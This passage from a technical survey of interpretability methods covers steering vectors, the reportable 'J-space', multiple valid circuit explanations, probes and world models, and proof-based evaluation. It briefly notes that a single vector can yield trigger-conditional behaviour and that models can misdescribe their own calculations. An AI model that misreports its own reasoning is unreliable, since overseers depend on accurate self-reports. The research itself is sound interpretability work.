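A single vector was enough to produce the conditional behaviour, even though the researchers added it on every prompt. The behaviour disappeared when they restored the original attention queries at the last token. The vector probably works by directing attention to the trigger, so a simple change to a model can rely on complicated mechanisms it already had.

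Whether a model acts on what its training data implies also depends on how it is fine-tuned. On the function and city tasks, applying LoRA to a single layer produced out-of-context reasoning, but applying it to every layer produced almost none. Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning every layer made the model overfit the training examples.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) extends the approach to training for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over six benchmarks, a single vector in one layer recovered a substantial part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But the effects of early-layer vectors became almost perpendicular to the vectors that worked in later layers, so the network had no single "reasoning direction" across all its layers.

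### Which states can a model put into words?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, proposes a way to identify the information that a model can report. Its "Jacobian lens" measures how a small change to the residual stream at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final residual stream at that position and later ones, averaged over many texts:

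$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream along the "lightning" direction makes the model more likely to write "lightning", now or later. The paper calls combinations of a few of these directions, usually up to 25, the J-space.

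This definition implies some link between the J-space and reports. To test whether other representations could produce reports equally well, the researchers split ordinary concept vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a J-space part, which accounted for only 6–7% of each vector's variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. Replacing the J-space part with that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. Results were similar for injected concepts.

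Researchers who can inspect a model's activations can therefore use the J-space to predict which concepts the model will name. It is less clear that the J-space predicts whether the model will detect an injection, since the new test mainly measures naming. The difference between naming and detection may also explain why findings about attention heads differ. Disabling the 1% of heads that best transmit J-space content lowered the rate of naming from 0.54 to 0.09 in Sonnet, while no single head mattered much for detection in Gemma. The Sonnet experiment also injected the concept only in the user's message, so attention had to carry it to the answer.

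A model may use information outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed length, it broke lines in about the right place, but no line length appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked it for the length, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the answer. So if a state is missing from the J-space during one task, the model may still be able to report it during another.

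The paper suggests that models use the J-space when they have to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt requires, and bypass it in more automatic tasks. But it states that its account cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. The lens finds only concepts with single-token names.

Arithmetic would be a good test of the proposed rule. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space before the answer, 49. If the rule is right, we should expect the model to be able to report them. We have less reason to expect it to describe accurately how it adds 4 and 17, because that step may be automatic. Lindsey notes that models can describe their own methods of calculation wrongly.

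## When does a convincing mechanism mislead about generalisation?

An explanation of how a model works may pass every test on familiar inputs and still lead researchers to expect the wrong behaviour on new ones. One reason is that several different explanations can pass the same tests.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation can pass the usual tests of a mechanism. They trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which makes it small enough to search exhaustively.

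They first tried every circuit in the network by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Next they worked in the other direction, searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results of each of two XOR algorithms. Interchange interventions (the swaps that Huang and colleagues used on the price task) gave perfect results in 159 cases, which included both algorithms.

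Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different steps or place the same steps in different neurons. Choosing the simplest did not narrow them down to one. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, but nobody can run this search on a language model to check.

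Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that having several explanations does no harm if each lets us predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but give the same experimental predictions. The reply works when the rival explanations give the same predictions for the inputs we care about. XOR has only four inputs, so two correct explanations must give the same answer for every input. Most tasks have far more inputs than anyone can test. The counting and nesting rules for brackets gave the same answers on every familiar string but opposite answers on the new ones.

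### When the map does the computing

A claim of causal abstraction needs a map from a network's activations to a program's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The two main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for each possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.

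Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer simply stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the rest of the network outputs 1 if $a + b$ lies between ½ and 1½, so the network computes XOR. Suppose someone then claims that the layer has already computed $p$ = ($a$ OR $b$) and $q$ = ($a$ AND $b$), and that the network outputs 1 when $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.

| State of the layer ($a$, $b$) | $p$ | $q$ | Answer |
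|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With an unrestricted map, this false claim passes every test, because the map computes OR and AND, which the layer never does. If a swap requires $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the map puts the layer into the state (0, 1), and the network gives the required answer, 1. If a swap requires $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, which no input produces, the map can use a spare state such as (3, 3), where the network gives the required answer, 0.

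The claim fails if we allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. With two dimensions available, $p$ must lie along one direction, given by a unit vector $u$, and $q$ along the direction at right angles to it. Let $t = (u_1 + u_2)^2$. Two swaps are enough to refute the claim:

- Moving the $p$ of (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives a state whose entries add up to $t$. The program has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the answer should be 1, and $t$ must lie between ½ and 1½.
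- Moving the $p$ of (0, 0) into (1, 1) gives a state whose entries add up to $2 - t$. The program has $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, so the answer should be 0, and $2 - t$ must lie outside that range.

The range is centred on 1, so $t$ and $2 - t$ are either both inside it or both outside. No direction passes both tests.

Sutter and colleagues found the same contrast in Pythia models on indirect object identification. Their program has one variable, the order in which the names appear. A flexible non-linear map matched this program almost perfectly to the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The map could even match the program to models with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained,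 and otherwise the quality of their match roughly followed the model's performance.

Restricting the maps therefore restores much of a causal claim's content, but Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to choose the restriction. Even linear maps may learn a little of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They also miss any variable that the model stores non-linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had then found such a variable playing a causal role in a pre-trained language model, but this is only partly reassuring because most searches have used linear methods.

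A second safeguard is to test the map on inputs it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. We would not expect a map to work on new names if it had only memorised which swap should give which answer.

### Simplified models that stop matching

Researchers often make a network easier to interpret by keeping only the main directions in which its activations vary. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model simplified this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

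Researchers trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention head by projecting its queries and keys onto a few main directions. With four directions, the simplified model reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. With eight directions, the simplified model did badly on brackets nested 11 or 12 levels deep, which the original could handle.

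Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. But when Friedman and colleagues tried a different simplification, making the head put all its attention on its highest-scoring token, the model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. So we cannot correct for the problem by assuming that simplified models always generalise worse.

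One likely cause is that the directions with the most variation are not always the ones that matter on difficult inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives the example of a small network that detects one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping two main directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

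Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. This gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single head, which appeared to be an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. A simplified version of an induction head may therefore make its copying look less general than it is.

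Researchers can compare a simplification with the original model on new inputs, or fit it to a wider range of data. Interventions in the original model, such as those Ameisen and colleagues used to check their graphs of addition, serve the same purpose. But a comparison covers only the inputs researchers thought to include. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time in fairly small models, and suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences.

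### Predicting orbits without gravity

A faithful description of a model's representations can still mislead us about how the model will use them. Probes can recover the board state from a model trained on Othello, so we might expect the model to use the board for other tasks too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning models on small amounts of new data and examining how they extrapolated from it.

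Their main example comes from physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the model had learned to predict orbits by using this law, it should need very little data to learn to predict the force.

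The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1% of the force values along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of test systems. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not depend on distance. When the researchers instead gave the true masses and positions to a simple prediction method, the same search on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

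That comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and so cannot be inferred from positions alone. The researchers reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, and by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect their motion. The formula they recovered was still wrong.

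For Othello, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each labelling every board 0 or 1 at random, so that sequences of moves leading to the same board had the same label. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared its answers on other sequences. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer whenever two sequences lead to the same board, and often give different answers when they lead to different boards. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

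| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights before fine-tuning | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Pre-trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Pre-training did not help the model treat identical boards alike, and it made the model worse at separating different ones. Yet the pre-trained model's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Its answers were more similar for different boards that allow the same next moves (a score of 0.458) than for boards that allow different moves (0.625), where a lower score means more similar answers. This fits the account by Rofin and colleagues, in which training only weakly supports information that isn't needed to predict the next move.

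However, the study does not show that the model learned nothing useful about the board. Pre-training raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict which colour had more pieces. The small datasets test what a model relies on when it has little evidence. They do not show whether it could learn to use the board with more data, or whether it already uses the board to choose moves.

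Knowing a rule from text may not be enough either. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor, although they had been trained on a great deal of physics text. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that Newton's law applied. The experiment therefore tested when a model applies a rule, which the GPT-2 greater-than circuit did not explain.

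### High scores for untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder, such as the one that Rofin and colleagues used on Gemma, breaks an activation vector $x$ down into features. In the version that Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mainly used, the calculation (leaving out constant offsets) is

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f$$

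The first matrix produces 64 times as many numbers as $x$ contains. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero, and the second matrix uses those 32 to compute $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

Because there are so many features, researchers often rely on automatic scores. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. A language model then uses that description to judge whether the words marked in other passages activate the feature. A feature scores well if these judgements are accurate.

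Heap and colleagues computed these description scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations were often similar too. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and the description scores fell to about chance.

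The control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still receives the same vector whenever "bank" appears, so a feature can respond only to "bank". Such a feature is easy to describe, but training did not create it, and it cannot explain an ability the network lacks. The score measures how well a description fits a feature's activity, not whether the network computes anything useful with that feature.

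Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random models' features still responded to only one or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small, and the paper cites earlier work that found clear differences in one-layer transformers and chess models. Interventions provide a further safeguard, because a result like the changed citation year in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be hard to get from a random network, which has no correct answers to change.

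### When a search finds nothing

It is tempting to treat an unsuccessful search for a mechanism as evidence that the model lacks the ability:

1. If the model can do a task, something inside it must carry the task out.
2. Researchers searched the model and found nothing that does so.
3. Therefore the model cannot do the task.

The first premise is sound, but the conclusion also requires that the search would have found any mechanism that exists. To guarantee this, researchers would need a decomposition that accounts for everything the network computes on all relevant inputs. None of the methods described so far provides one. The graphs for Haiku, for example, leave part of the computation in error nodes.

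Researchers can miss a mechanism for several reasons. It may depend on directions with little variation, like the hard feature that two main directions left out. It may be spread over a huge number of parts, like Gemma's circuit for detecting injected concepts. Or it may be inactive on the tested prompts, like the abilities that fine-tuning hid in the experiments by Jain and colleagues.

A failed search can still count as evidence if we know how good the search is. Researchers could train mechanisms into similar models on purpose and measure the share $d$ that their method finds. If the probability of a mechanism being present was $\pi$ before the search, and the method never reports one that isn't there, then

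$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 50%. If a method that finds 80% of mechanisms finds nothing, the probability that a mechanism is present falls to about 17%. If the method finds only 20% of mechanisms, the probability falls to about 44%. The true reductions may be smaller, because mechanisms that researchers planted are probably easier to find than natural ones.

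Sometimes the architecture alone is enough to rule out a particular mechanism, without a search for it. For example, a standard one-layer transformer cannot contain the usual induction circuit. But the model may still get some of the same answers right through a different mechanism.

### How far proofs reach

A proof can cover the parts of a network nobody understands by assuming they reduce accuracy as much as possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The models received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

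In this simple mechanism, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. Proving that the mechanism works requires showing that the small irregularities in the weights never add up to a wrong answer, or at least putting an upper limit on how often they do.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all $64^4$ inputs (about 16.8 million). Other proofs use the mechanism to avoid checking every case. One, for example, treats attention and copying separately and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. The table shows the average accuracy each proof guarantees and roughly how many arithmetic operations it takes.

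| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the mechanism to check fewer cases | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also approximate attention and the direct route to the output | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what the model does. The shorter proofs guarantee much less, although the models' actual accuracy is the same. Parts of the weights look like noise, and a short proof must assume that all the errors they cause push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors build up quickly from one component to the next, which is a serious obstacle to proofs about deeper networks.

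*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation and cites two further papers on the method, one from 2024 and one from 2025. Each proof gives a firm prediction for every input in the chosen distribution, including untested ones. It does not cover inputs outside that distribution, so a guarantee for four numbers does not extend to five.

### Controls for one claim

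For language models, researchers have to rely on controls instead. For example, four controls would further test the claim by Huang and colleagues that Llama checks a price against each bound of a range separately.

Researchers could run the same search for the two checks in a copy of Llama with random weights. The random weights should have the same average and spread as the originals, as in the study by Heap and colleagues, so that a difference in scale cannot explain the result. If the search succeeds there too, we learn little from its success in the trained model. If it fails, the trained model contains something that the random one lacks, but we still don't know which program the trained model follows.

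**A rival mechanism.** The model could instead measure how far the price $x$ is from the middle of the range. With a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$, it would answer yes if

$$\left|x - \frac{L+U}{2}\right| < \frac{U-L}{2}$$

A model that judges whether a price falls within a range could check the lower and upper limits separately, or it could compare the price's distance from the middle of the range with half the range's width. Both programs give the same answer on every prompt, so only an intervention can distinguish them. For a range of $5 to $10, prices of $3 and $12 are both $4.50 from the middle. If the model uses the distance program, swapping the stored distance between these two prompts would leave both answers as no. If it uses the two checks, replacing the lower-limit result for the $3 item with the one for the $12 item should change the answer to yes. Researchers should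 search equally hard for both programs, and fit the map between each program and the model's activations on one set of prices before testing it on another.

If the two checks are a general method for comparing numbers, the directions researchers found using prices should also control answers on a held-out task, such as whether a year falls within a given period. Researchers should not adjust the directions for the new task, because a flexible enough adjustment could make almost any program fit.

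Before running the prompts about years, the researchers would write down which swaps should change the answer, how often, and how low a success rate would count as failure. They would also record the rival program's predictions. If the swaps then failed on years, the two-check account could still be right about prices, but the researchers would no longer have good reason to expect it to apply to other comparisons.
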